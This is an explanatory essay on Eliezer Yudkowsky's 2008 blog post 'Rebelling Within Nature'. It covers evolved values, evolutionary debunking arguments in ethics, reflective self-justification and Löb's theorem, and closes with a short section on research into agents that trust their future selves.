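# Yudkowsky's "Rebelling Within Nature": judging evolved values with an evolved mind

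## The post and the mistake it corrects

"Rebelling Within Nature" is a blog post about the foundations of morality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. It appeared on 13 July 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality and its failures, and is now also on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog. The post addresses a problem for anyone who accepts that human feelings evolved. Suppose a woman learns that natural selection built her to love her children, resent her superiors and favour her own group, and she would rather not follow these feelings just because they evolved. What can she use to decide which of them to keep? Yudkowsky answers that she has only the rest of her evolved mind, and that this is no reason for despair. When LessWrong readers later went through his old posts again in order, they summarized this one in *[SEQ RERUN] Rebelling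 Within Nature* as the claim that people who rebel against their own nature are acting in accordance with it.

The post belongs to Yudkowsky's series on metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. LessWrong's *Metaethics* page dates the series to between June and August 2008. Yudkowsky was publishing almost daily, and the posts build on one another. "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (8 July) is about how a mind can check its own ways of reasoning, and "Fundamental Doubts" (12 July) is about how far people can doubt the sources of their own beliefs. "Probability is Subjectively Objective" followed "Rebelling Within Nature". Yudkowsky had not yet explained what he takes "right" and "should" to mean when he wrote the post, and he tells readers that he is jumping ahead to an answer he can only justify later.

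### What selection favours and what people want

Natural selection has no aims. Genes whose effects lead to more copies of themselves become more common, and as Yudkowsky stresses in *An Alien God* (2007), nothing outside this process chooses which genes would be a good idea. His example is old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not change how many offspring an elephant has, so no gene for a painless death spreads. Saying that selection "favoured" a trait is shorthand for saying that the genes behind it left more copies.

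Copies in relatives count too. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper (both measured in likely reproduction), and r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene. For a daughter r is 1/2 and for a nephew 1/4. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, works through the case of a woman with one piece of food to give away. Selection favours giving it to the nephew only if he would gain more than twice what the daughter would. Biologists call the whole quantity, one's own reproduction plus the suitably discounted reproduction of kin, inclusive fitness.

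Hardly anyone has ever wanted inclusive fitness. People have sex with condoms, for example, which a creature that cared only about copies of its genes would see no point in doing. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why people want other things. Brains learned from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, and the rewards came from things close at hand that usually went along with reproducing, such as fat, sugar, sex and allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those same things. Selection works by small changes, so it could not redesign the brain around one explicit goal, and instead produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

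An evolved value is something a person cares about because natural selection built minds that come to care about it, directly or through culture. The caring is still sincere. A mother who loves her child isn't secretly counting genes, even though a biologist would explain her love by how it helped genes spread. Newcomers to evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, often confuse that explanation with her motive and conclude that all love is disguised selfishness. Yudkowsky writes that he never made this mistake. He made a different one, which starts from a more respectable idea.

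### The tradition of rebellion

If people want things that selection does not favour, they can oppose it. T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist who defended Darwin in public, urged them to do so in "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He was answering writers who hoped to derive moral rules from evolution. Huxley granted that the moral sentiments had probably evolved, but argued that the immoral ones had too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Since evolution explains both, it gives no reason to prefer either. He added that "fittest" does not mean "best". If the northern hemisphere froze over again, the fittest plants might be lichens. Huxley concluded that societies improve morally by combating the "cosmic process", his term for evolution at large, not by imitating it or running away from it.

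Yudkowsky opens his post with that conclusion. He pairs it with a saying he half remembers from "some Zen Master or other", that Westerners who think they are rebelling against nature don't notice that they are acting according to nature. He accepts the point but denies that it embarrasses anyone, because scientifically minded Westerners know perfectly well that they act within nature.

Huxley's first critics had already pressed him on this. The Spectator objected on 27 May 1893 that evolution is as much at work in moral obligation as in the falcon's beak, and that by "combating" Huxley could only mean "modifying". In his preface to the 1894 edition of *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley called it an "apparent paradox" that ethical nature is both the child and the enemy of cosmic nature, but maintained that it was true. Even in the lecture, he had described human intelligence as akin to the energy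 that pervades the universe. The philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), inferred from such expressions that Huxley had not given up his evolutionary convictions. So it would be unfair to read him as claiming to stand outside nature. Huxley also remarked that an account of how the sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken the intuition that one thing is beautiful and another ugly, a point the young Yudkowsky could have used.

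Richard Dawkins made the best-known modern call to rebel at the end of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes are replicators, things that get copied, and so are memes, his word for units of culture such as songs or creeds. "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", he wrote, adding that people could even cultivate a pure, disinterested altruism that has no place in nature. In *Re-enchanting Humanity*, the social theorist Murray Bookchin quotes the passage and asks what gives human beings this privilege. Dawkins's reply amounts to saying that they have the power, without explaining where it comes from. The psychologist Keith Stanovich takes up the same call in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He argues that people are vehicles that genes built for their own replication, but that people can use reflective reasoning to pursue their own goals when those conflict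 with the genes' replication.

George C. Williams, one of the biologists whose work lies behind Dawkins's book, thought Huxley's description of nature's "moral indifference" was too mild and preferred "gross immorality". As evidence, he listed many cases of infanticide, cannibalism and forced mating in animals. Male langur monkeys, for example, take over a group of females and kill the unweaned infants, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner. He also answered a charge, which he attributed to the biologist Gunther Stent, that rebelling against one's own genes is a contradiction. Williams replied that people do it whenever they dye their hair or have their tonsils out, and that the larger rebellion, against the spread of genes over generations, is even less of a contradiction. He argued that evolution is powerful but stupid. People now use hands that evolved for swinging through trees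 to turn doorknobs, and they can likewise use instincts for nepotism and deal-making to help strangers.

Williams then advises people to be suspicious of attitudes that come from family life and group loyalty, because such attitudes "must be there to serve the enemy's cause, not ours". Yudkowsky had adopted almost the same rule as a teenager. Williams puts his hope in causes that selection does not directly favour, and his examples include the saving of souls, the dictatorship of the proletariat and the triumph of the master race. These examples show the rule's weakness, which is that freedom from direct selection doesn't distinguish good causes from bad ones. That requires some other standard, which Williams takes for granted.

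The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, whose fieldwork had supplied the langur case, agreed in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* (1988) that nobody should look to nature for moral models. But she pointed out that judgments of nature also depend on who is judging. When a female baboon mates with a second male, the first may take it as betrayal, while for the female it may be a way of winning protection for her infant. Humans are partial too, since they admire people who nurture children and feel nothing similar about tadpoles. Hrdy doubted that anyone could devise a broadly acceptable moral system free of the legacy of selection, because nature did much to shape the "higher moral sense" that people hope to use against it. Yudkowsky made the same observation central to his post twenty years later. Hrdy was more pessimistic, and expected that very few people could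 keep up the fight against nature for long.

### Yudkowsky's own rebellion

Yudkowsky recounts how he came to make the mistake. At about nine, he found a volume for parents in his family's set of *Childcraft*, a children's encyclopedia. It described the drinking, drugs, reckless driving and tearful accusations of the teenage years, and he resolved to have no part in them. At fourteen or fifteen, he read a magazine article about evolutionary psychology, and then Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on the subject. He now thought teenagers behave as they do because physically adult people who spend ten more years in school feel this as low rank in a tribe, so they accuse the chiefs of corruption and plot to set up on their own. He offers no evidence for this account, and it may well be wrong, but his later argument doesn't depend on it. More important, he began to ask whether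 an emotion should exist at all, when previously he had asked whether it suited its circumstances.

From there he went wrong "at the last turn". He reasoned that if teenage revolt was left over from life on the savanna, it was a distortion, and a clear-headed person should disable the feeling or lean the other way until its influence was gone. He calls this unwinding, which means trying to undo the effect of a distrusted source on one's own thinking. One of the post's first commenters objected to this step, asking whether the feelings might have been fine and the society distorted. The objection is a good one, because if an old instinct fits badly with a modern school, one could fix the mismatch by changing either one.

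He then went through the varieties of altruism. He counted the desire for power to use for the good of one's tribe as a distortion, because it had an obvious evolutionary explanation. He treated the wish to be good in ways one's friends approve of, and the wish to do good for fame, the same way. He also rejected helping only one's family or nation, as a leftover of ancient selection pressures, but he kept the plain will to help people.

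But evolution explains the will to help as well. Yudkowsky says that in hindsight the causality is as obvious there as it is with teenage rebellion. If he had rejected motives just because they evolved, he would have rejected the will to help too. He didn't, so he was judging motives by something else, probably the will to help itself. Someone who already wants people to be better off will see altruism limited to relatives as incomplete and altruism for show as fake. He used the evolutionary explanation as an argument against motives he had other reasons to dislike.

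Some of those grounds may have been sound. If ancestors who seized power left more descendants whether or not their tribe benefited, then a would-be ruler's certainty about ruling well is poor evidence that they would. This is a sensible use of evolutionary psychology, but it relies on the good of the tribe as the measure of ruling well. It shows that a motive fails by the standard of helping people, but not whether to hold that standard.

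The young Yudkowsky had an argument for his exception. He thought that the true morality, once one gets past evolution, is unlikely to contain a rule that this person matters and that one doesn't, so everyone should matter equally. But equality determines only how concern is shared out. If every person has the same weight w, the requirement is met whether w is positive, zero (nobody matters), or negative (misery is better than happiness). To get from equal concern to helping people, he also had to assume that people matter and that it is better for them to be happy than sad, which was just the sort of conviction he had resolved to distrust.

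Yudkowsky recalls that he did ask himself the question, but dismissed it with "It just seems like one of the best guesses". He judges himself harshly for having gone as far as "the first fringes of real distress, and then stop[ped] thinking", a habit he had criticised in an earlier post about people who test their beliefs everywhere except where they are weakest. He adds that a principle such as equal concern for everyone appeals to the people who pick it, but because it also looks philosophically simple, they easily forget that the appeal has a history like any other feeling's. Had he been consistent and rejected the will to help as well, his position would have been no better founded, since he would still have been using a mind that evolution had built to reject it.

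## Why every judgement of evolved values uses evolved values

What was true of the teenage Yudkowsky is true of everyone, according to his post. He never sets the argument out formally, but its steps are roughly these:

1. A person can judge a feeling only by using something else in their own mind, such as another feeling, a value or a standard of good argument.
2. Natural selection built the feelings that people are born to develop.
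3. The values that people learn from others first won acceptance through arguments that appealed to those built-in feelings.
4. The standards people bring to moral argument also come from natural selection, including the taste for simple principles and the sense that "it merely evolved" is a poor justification.
5. So every judgement of an evolved value uses other products of evolution (from 1 to 4).
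6. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a value, it would also discredit the judgement that rejected the value.
7. Therefore the fact that a value evolved is not, by itself, a good reason to reject it (from 5 and 6).

### Fighting one feeling with another

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with Jonas Salk, who developed the first effective polio vaccine. If Salk ever had to fight laziness, he was fighting an evolved tendency, since reluctance to work saves energy. He would have fought it with other evolved feelings, perhaps friendship extended to all humanity, a hero's wish to protect the tribe, or an unadmitted desire for fame. Yudkowsky concedes that he hasn't read a biography of Salk, but the argument only requires that Salk had some motive for overcoming laziness. Similarly, someone who thinks "I should not want to kill my enemies" may be moved by sympathy or a sense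 of fairness, but either feeling is part of the same brain as the wish to kill.

People who hope for a more neutral judge are imagining what Yudkowsky calls the ghost of perfect emptiness, a judge with no built-in assumptions or values who could still assess arguments. His earlier post *No Universally Compelling Arguments* argues against this idea. A mind is a physical system, and agreeing with an argument is a physical event in it, such as a transistor's output going to +3 volts. For any argument, someone could in principle build a nearly identical system with an extra part that sends the output to −3 volts instead. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind as well as the argument.

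The post also gives an example from probability, in which two reasoners watch four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each colour before taking the proportion, and so gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. The other gives it 2/7 and may also be reasoning correctly. Someone who was certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour, and who saw that no ball went back in, would conclude that two red and five white remained. The two reasoners differ in their priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky writes that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock. A reasoner with no prior would not be fairer than these two, because it could not use the balls to predict anything.

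"Rebelling Within Nature" makes a good case that no argument would persuade every possible mind. It doesn't show that all starting points are equally good, and Yudkowsky doesn't think they are.

### Taught values

Yudkowsky's argument about evolution also covers the many values that come from parents and teachers, which he traces back to built-in feelings. Parents teach a value because its supporters won a debate in their civilization. The people in that debate appealed to other moral principles, which earlier people had defended by appealing to built-in feelings. For example, the British campaigners against the slave trade used the slogan "Am I not a man and a brother?" to get hearers to extend a feeling about family to a stranger.

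One of the post's first readers, Elliot, asked why Yudkowsky gave so much credit to genes and none to memes. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think people had any memetic emotions, though he could be wrong, and that memes exist within a framework set by evolved brains. He referred Elliot to "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Elliot answered that evolution gave people brains that can create any kind of knowledge, so the details of their design no longer limit culture. Yudkowsky called this a well-known fallacy, saying that human psychology strongly constrains the culture people acquire. Elliot then pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming human psychology comes largely from genes, which was the original question.

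Elliot was right about that, and a reading list doesn't settle how much of morality culture could have produced independently. But Yudkowsky could concede some of this without losing his argument. If some values didn't come from built-in feelings at all, someone who used them to judge an evolved feeling would still be using something they didn't choose, put there by an undirected process. The third premise would be historically false, and people would have a second standpoint from which to judge their evolved feelings, but it wouldn't be neutral.

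A later commenter described how culture and evolution can work together. He imagined meeting a woman on the other side of the world, where no child could be traced to him, and was sure he would still use contraception. He attributed this to his parents, his school and the media, which had connected unplanned pregnancy with his brain's ordinary machinery for preventing bad things. If he was right, evolution gave him the capacity to worry and culture directed it at unplanned pregnancy.

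### Unwinding the unwinders

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave people their aesthetic liking for simple principles, their habit of treating moral views as claims one can argue for, and their feeling that a motive needs a better defence than "it evolved". He writes, "If you really try to unwind outside the system, you'll unwind your unwinders." Someone who managed to remove everything with an evolutionary cause would also remove the suspicion of evolved motives that made them start.

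Yudkowsky gives no evidence that selection specifically favoured a taste for simple moral principles. The taste might be a side effect of selection for something else, such as quick learning. That would be enough for his argument, which requires only that the taste has a cause in human evolution, not that it was useful.

So people have to go on judging their feelings with the minds they have. Yudkowsky encourages them to keep asking whether a feeling should exist at all, as he began doing as a teenager, but to count its evolutionary origin neither for it nor against it. Motherly love spread because it protected children who were likely to carry the same genes. This explains why mothers love their children, but it doesn't show that the love is good because it is natural, or suspect because it helped genes spread. To decide whether motherly love is good, one should look at its effects, such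 as what it does for children and what mothers give up.

In biology, Hamilton's rule gives a reason to expect mothers to favour their own children even when other children need help more. Whether this is a fault is a separate question, which people answer by consulting their sympathy and sense of fairness.

### The Bible and the brain

Two days before "Rebelling Within Nature", Yudkowsky published *The Genetic Fallacy*, which gives advice that seems to contradict it. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief or feeling is justified from its origin alone ("genetic" here means "of origin", not "of genes"). Yudkowsky agrees that this is a mistake in logic. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have since confirmed the structure. Yudkowsky also defends suspicion of origins, however,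 as a rule of thumb for people, who find it hard to get rid of an idea once they have it.

Yudkowsky's example is people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible but still think it is full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He says they would do better to doubt anything they believe because the Bible said it. They shouldn't just adopt the opposite beliefs, since an unreliable source isn't always wrong. But if they re-examine everything they learned from a source they have rejected and conclude that all of it was right, they should be extremely suspicious. The philosopher Peter Singer makes a similar point in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) about people who have given up Christianity but still have the intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that they got from it.

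Evolution seems to be a source of this kind. Yudkowsky calls it a "blind mad idiot god" and believes it built self-deception into people. By his own rule, people should worry if they learn this, review the feelings evolution gave them, and conclude that kindness is still good.

Yudkowsky had dealt with this difficulty in "Fundamental Doubts", the post that came between the other two. In *The Matrix*, Neo discovers that he has spent his life in a simulation run by machines. He has reason to doubt all the physics he knows, because he learned it at a school inside the simulation. He could try to rethink every lesson, but if the machines were also tampering with his thoughts, he would have nothing reliable to do this with. Yudkowsky argues that people can discard the Bible's influence and still think, since "atheists walk the Earth without falling into comas". They can't do the same with evolution's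 influence, because evolution produced the brain they think with, and trying would be like distrusting neurons and so deciding to think without a brain.

A former believer can reread Leviticus with the help of experience, other books and ordinary sympathy, but a person who set aside everything that evolution influenced would have no mind left to judge with. More limited suspicions, like the one about would-be rulers, are still possible, and Yudkowsky says that people can find specific corrections for specific evolved biases.

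This shows that demanding a completely fresh start is unreasonable. But something can be impossible to set aside and still be mistaken, and Yudkowsky admits that people can use the same untrustworthy brains to doubt even the most basic things. The comparison with benzene also has a gap. Experiments supported the ring structure independently, which made Kekulé's dream irrelevant, but Yudkowsky doesn't say what could support kindness in the same way. Some philosophers think reason can.

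### Whether reason can reach beyond evolution

The argument shows that people judge with evolved faculties, but these faculties may be able to find more than what was useful to their ancestors. Human arithmetic has an evolutionary history too, but 7 + 5 would equal 12 even if no animal had ever learned to count. Evolved minds might discover moral truths in the same way. Yudkowsky can't use his post to deny this, because he insists there that a thought's cause is distinct from its justification. His argument is therefore compatible with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. He says himself that he hasn't proved that there is no morality.

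Singer hopes to use reason to separate moral judgements that people owe to their evolutionary and cultural history from those with a rational basis. He draws on work by psychologist Joshua Greene, who scanned people's brains while they considered killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Most people approve of throwing a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead, but not of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found that cases like pushing the stranger produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and that the minority who approved of such acts took longer to answer.

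Singer thinks people inherited a strong reaction against pushing someone, and none against throwing a switch, because for most of human history they could kill each other only at close quarters. He sees no moral importance in this difference and concludes that reason favours saving the five in both cases. He doesn't think the judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from the evolutionary past. He called the brain data preliminary and accepted that they couldn't prove any moral view. The longer response times may show that people were reasoning, but they don't show whether the reasoning was correct.

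Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, developed this into a defence of impartial concern for everyone. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it equally rational to pursue one's own good and to give everyone's good the same weight, a principle called universal benevolence, and he saw no way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer chose universal benevolence, using an evolutionary debunking argument, which holds that moral beliefs lose support if evolution would have produced them whether or not they were true. Selection favours creatures that care most about themselves and their relatives, so it can explain why people believe in self-interest and partiality. It can't easily explain belief in universal benevolence, because a creature that lived by it would probably leave fewer descendants.

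De Lazari-Radek and Singer still had to explain how evolved minds came to grasp a principle like universal benevolence. Davies (2015), an unpublished draft criticising their view, summarises their answer. They argue that reasoning was useful, and that evolution was more likely to produce a general ability to reason than one limited to useful conclusions. With that general ability, people can also discover truths with no survival value, such as Fermat's last theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2). They may even discover truths that are bad for survival, and universal benevolence would be one of these. De Lazari-Radek and Singer place most trust in an intuition that seems self-evident after careful reflection, that other careful thinkers share, and that can't plausibly be explained by evolution or any other process that doesn't tend to produce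 true beliefs.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer a serious alternative to Yudkowsky's view because they grant that reason evolved. They disagree with him about whether a value's origin can count against it. Yudkowsky says that an evolutionary origin alone can't, while they use partiality's evolutionary origin as an argument against it.

In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), the philosopher Guy Kahane thinks that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument undermines itself. He points out that universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. It gives no guidance without a further belief, such as that suffering is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that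 suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that reason independently confirms this belief, but a parent could then say the same of the belief that parents owe more to their own children.

The young Yudkowsky's case for helping everyone had the same gap. Davies raises a related objection to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, that from the point of view of the universe, perhaps no one's good matters more than anyone else's because no one's good matters at all.

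De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw that their argument might threaten beliefs about well-being. They answered that if every theory of well-being had a debunking explanation, none would have an advantage over the others, and one of them could still be true. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that they hold all these opinions because of brainwashing, they shouldn't simply resume their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think the leader is great.

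In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) later called their own argument "persuasive but not decisive". They were replying partly to the philosopher Roger Crisp, who had objected that evolution favours something closer to care for one's kin than to pure selfishness or pure benevolence, so it debunks pure selfishness no more than pure benevolence. They answered that pursuing one's own interests usually helps one to reproduce, whereas making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. They also thought arithmetic a poor model for morality, because a false moral belief can be as useful for survival as a true one, while our ancestors would have gained nothing from getting their arithmetic wrong.

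Crisp (2025) still thinks that egoism can survive debunking. He writes that if the usefulness of mathematical ability doesn't undermine 7 + 5 = 12, an egoist can say that the usefulness of self-interest doesn't undermine egoism. But he has moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion. He imagines one planet where people sacrifice value for no reason, and another where people give up their own good for others and don't care whose good it is. The people on the first planet now seem to him less rational than those on the second.

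Crisp's comparison of the planets is an ordinary moral argument, and Kahane's reply doesn't rule out using such arguments to support impartial concern. Kahane objects instead to using evolutionary origins to sort the beliefs that reason supports from those it doesn't, and Yudkowsky agrees with him on that point.

### A judge among the parties

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, also denied that people can judge morality from outside it, but he drew a realist conclusion. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he uses the Chinese word *Tao* for moral principles that he finds in many civilizations, such as duties to parents, to children and to the weak. He argues that reformers who reject these principles for the sake of future generations are keeping one traditional duty and using it to attack the rest. He calls this "a rebellion of the branches against the tree". The description also fits the teenage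 Yudkowsky, who rejected loyalty to family and nation for the sake of kindness.

Lewis thought that these principles were true and that people know them as they know axioms, without proof. He thought instincts could not replace them, because instincts conflict and people need some further knowledge to decide which to follow. He argued that this knowledge can't be another instinct, because "the judge cannot be one of the parties judged". If Lewis is right, Salk needed something besides feelings to decide between his conflicting feelings.

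Another critic, a commenter called Caledonian, said that it was absurd to speak of rebelling against one's own goals, because deeper goals simply create and destroy shallower ones. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't believe the mind contains any such ranking. When people judge one part of themselves, he wrote, the whole person does the judging and every part contributes its weight. On this view, the part being judged can influence the judgement, much as a club member can vote on their own expulsion.

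Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had switched from goals to emotions, and said cognitive scientists commonly accept that goals form hierarchies. The complaint is partly fair. Someone who visits the dentist only to keep their teeth healthy will stop going if they find a better way to do it. But a person can want health and pleasure without wanting either for the sake of the other, so knowing which goals serve which may not tell them how to choose between the two. Even if Caledonian was right about deeper goals, those goals would also have come from evolution or upbringing.

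One of the post's other commenters asked how anyone could then rank moral feelings. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had proposed five foundations of morality, which the commenter listed as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The commenter thought that if origins can neither support nor discredit any of them, nothing could put harm and fairness above the other three. In the post, Yudkowsky advises adding up the considerations on each side using one's whole present morality. A loyal gang member might do this, notice what the gang does to outsiders, and come to trust loyalty less. But a member who started out more loyal might weigh the same facts and come to trust their sympathy for outsiders less, and the argument so far gives no way to tell which of them is mistaken.

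## How a mind can examine itself without arguing in a circle

Both gang members judged their values by those same values, so a sceptic could say that both argued in a circle. Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge about factual beliefs in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, published five days before "Rebelling Within Nature". He extended the answer to morality later that month, but it works less well there.

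### The regress of reasons

Someone might expect the Sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of earlier days, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. The laws of gravitation don't justify that assumption, because a sceptic can ask why they will still hold tomorrow. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, doesn't justify it either, because its successes are all in the past too. If every reason needs a further reason, the questions never end. If they may end in an assumption that nobody has to justify, then anyone can defend a nonsensical belief by assuming it without justification.

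Probability theory doesn't remove the difficulty, because reasoners with different priors can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Yudkowsky uses the example of an urn that has yielded 3 red and 6 white balls. One reasoner follows Laplace's rule and gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. Another is sure that the urn began with 10 balls of each colour and that nobody puts balls back, and so gives a chance of 7/11.

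The two reasoners even disagree about whether drawing a red ball makes another more or less likely. Before the first draw, both put the chance of red at 1/2. If that ball is red, the first reasoner raises the chance for the next one to 2/3 and the second lowers it to 9/19. Someone who took both pictures of the urn seriously could use the draws to compare them, but would first have to decide how likely each picture was.

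Yudkowsky takes this to an extreme by imagining minds that apply the second reasoner's pattern to everything. They think the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a method that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their rule, a long record of failure is a strong reason to expect success. When they use their method to evaluate itself, they conclude that it is sound, so a mind can approve of its own reasoning even when that reasoning is badly wrong.

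### Loops and circles

Yudkowsky's own reasons for trusting induction, the practice of generalising from past cases, are also circular. He expects the future to resemble the past, at the simplest and most stable level he can find, because this rule has usually worked. A simple universe would explain why it works, and natural selection can explain how such a universe came to contain brains that notice its regularities. All of these claims rely on induction.

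In what Yudkowsky calls a reflective loop, a person uses their present ways of thinking to examine and correct those same ways of thinking. He sees no better option. The ghost of perfect emptiness isn't available, and using less than one's best thinking would only make the examination worse. Even trusting a computer program instead would be a decision made with one's own brain. Yudkowsky refuses to put any principle beyond question, including induction and Occam's razor, even though he has to use them to do the questioning.

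Yudkowsky's example of a bad circle is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One reads "everything on this sheet is true" and the other reads "a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." The sentences support each other completely, but nothing connects the ink to any helium atom. If a person could learn about helium by believing them, that person could learn about the whole universe in a living room with the blinds drawn. Human brains are connected to the world, both through the senses and through the deaths of ancestors who predicted badly.

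When a mind examines itself, a good argument seems to need a believable account of how the mind came to know what it thinks it knows. The argument also has to be able to fail. If the future stopped resembling the past, Yudkowsky would have to doubt induction. He applies similar reasoning to people who believe the Bible because it says it is the word of God. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had never been wrong about anything, he would take its statement about its own origin more seriously because of that record. When a book's record is poor, any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt its claim to be reliable.

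Critics have complained that this gives no usable test. One commenter argued that if only some circular arguments are valid, something must distinguish them, and Yudkowsky doesn't say what. He wrote that people should be able to tell loops from circles "by common sense", but conceded that someone attached to a bad circle will just call it a reflective loop. In "My Kind of Reflection", which LessWrong's *Reflective Reasoning* page dates to 10 July, he admitted that he had not formalised the idea. It came from his thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code.

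The complaint seems right, though limited. Asking for a causal account and for a way to fail is the beginning of a test, but nobody can apply it without induction. The anti-inductive minds could hear the whole story about natural selection and conclude that brains which have worked for so long are bound to stop working. Yudkowsky's test can help someone who already reasons fairly well find particular faults, but not someone who reasons backwards, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

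### Why a system can't vouch for itself

Löb's theorem shows exactly how self-trust goes wrong in mathematics. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms and rules for proving facts about whole numbers. The logician Martin Löb showed that PA can prove "if PA proves X, then X" only if PA can already prove X. So unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true, even though nobody has ever found a false statement that it proves.

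Yudkowsky explains why in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. Suppose that PA could prove this guarantee: "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". Logicians can build a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then 1 + 2 = 5". The following steps can then all take place inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA also proves that it proves L.
2. Putting L together with the fact that PA proves L, PA proves 1 + 2 = 5.
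3. By the guarantee, 1 + 2 = 5.
4. So if PA proves L, then 1 + 2 = 5. But this is L, so PA has now proved L.
5. PA can confirm that it has proved L, and L then yields 1 + 2 = 5.

A guarantee that looked harmless has led to a false sum. The same steps work for any other statement, so a system that could give this guarantee for every statement would prove everything.

Yudkowsky applied the theorem to self-trust in "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself", which *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* dates to 19 August 2008. It is safe to add axioms to PA stating that whatever PA proves is true. This makes a new, slightly stronger system, but the extra axioms cover only what PA proves. It is disastrous if they also cover whatever the new system proves. He compares that system to a calculator that works out 2 + 3 by predicting what it will display when someone presses those keys. It could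 display 54 and be correct about what it displays. He advises people to believe something because of a particular argument for it, and never because they already believe it.

Yudkowsky's use of induction still leads him to endorse induction. He wrote that he had not managed to show this was inconsistent and suspected it might be valid. Löb's theorem is about proof, whereas induction yields only degrees of confidence.

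That difference later mattered to research. According to LessWrong's *Löb's Theorem* page, the obstacle was a major topic from about 2011 to 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the researcher Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't arise for agents who reason with probabilities. The paper also requires something weaker than a proof of soundness. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self.

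They study agents that take whatever action they would have wanted to commit themselves to in advance. Their simplest theorem covers an agent that settles its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If the agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by altering itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

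A further theorem covers an agent that decides case by case and knows how it will make a later choice, but not what it will choose. To prove it, they have to assume, among other things, that the agent's estimate of how good that choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present all the results as sketches.

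Demski and colleagues define precisely what it would mean for a mind to examine itself and want no changes, which is part of Yudkowsky's idea. But wanting no changes isn't evidence that a mind is right, as the anti-inductive minds illustrate. Yudkowsky (2016) named the general problem in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Two otherwise similar AIs may differ in one property and each want to keep its own version, so they can't settle which version is right by examining themselves.

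### Whether selection rewarded moral truth

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky grants that most randomly generated minds would still be mistaken after reaching reflective coherence, the state in which a mind examines itself by its own standards and finds nothing to change. But human minds aren't random, because natural selection shaped them. Ancestors who expected past patterns not to continue would have died young, so people have some reason to think that their starting point for factual beliefs was decent.

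An ancestor who was wrong about where the cliff edge was might fall off, so a belief about the edge was useful because it was right. The same may not be true of values, since it is harder to see how being right about morality would have helped.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street turned this difficulty into an argument against realism about value, including moral realism. Her premise is that selection shaped basic tendencies, such as feeling that a child's danger calls for a response, and that people would hold very different values if those tendencies had been very different. If humans had evolved more like lions, for instance, men might often feel that killing another male's young was called for. Street doesn't claim that genes dictate moral opinions, and she allows a large role for culture and reflection.

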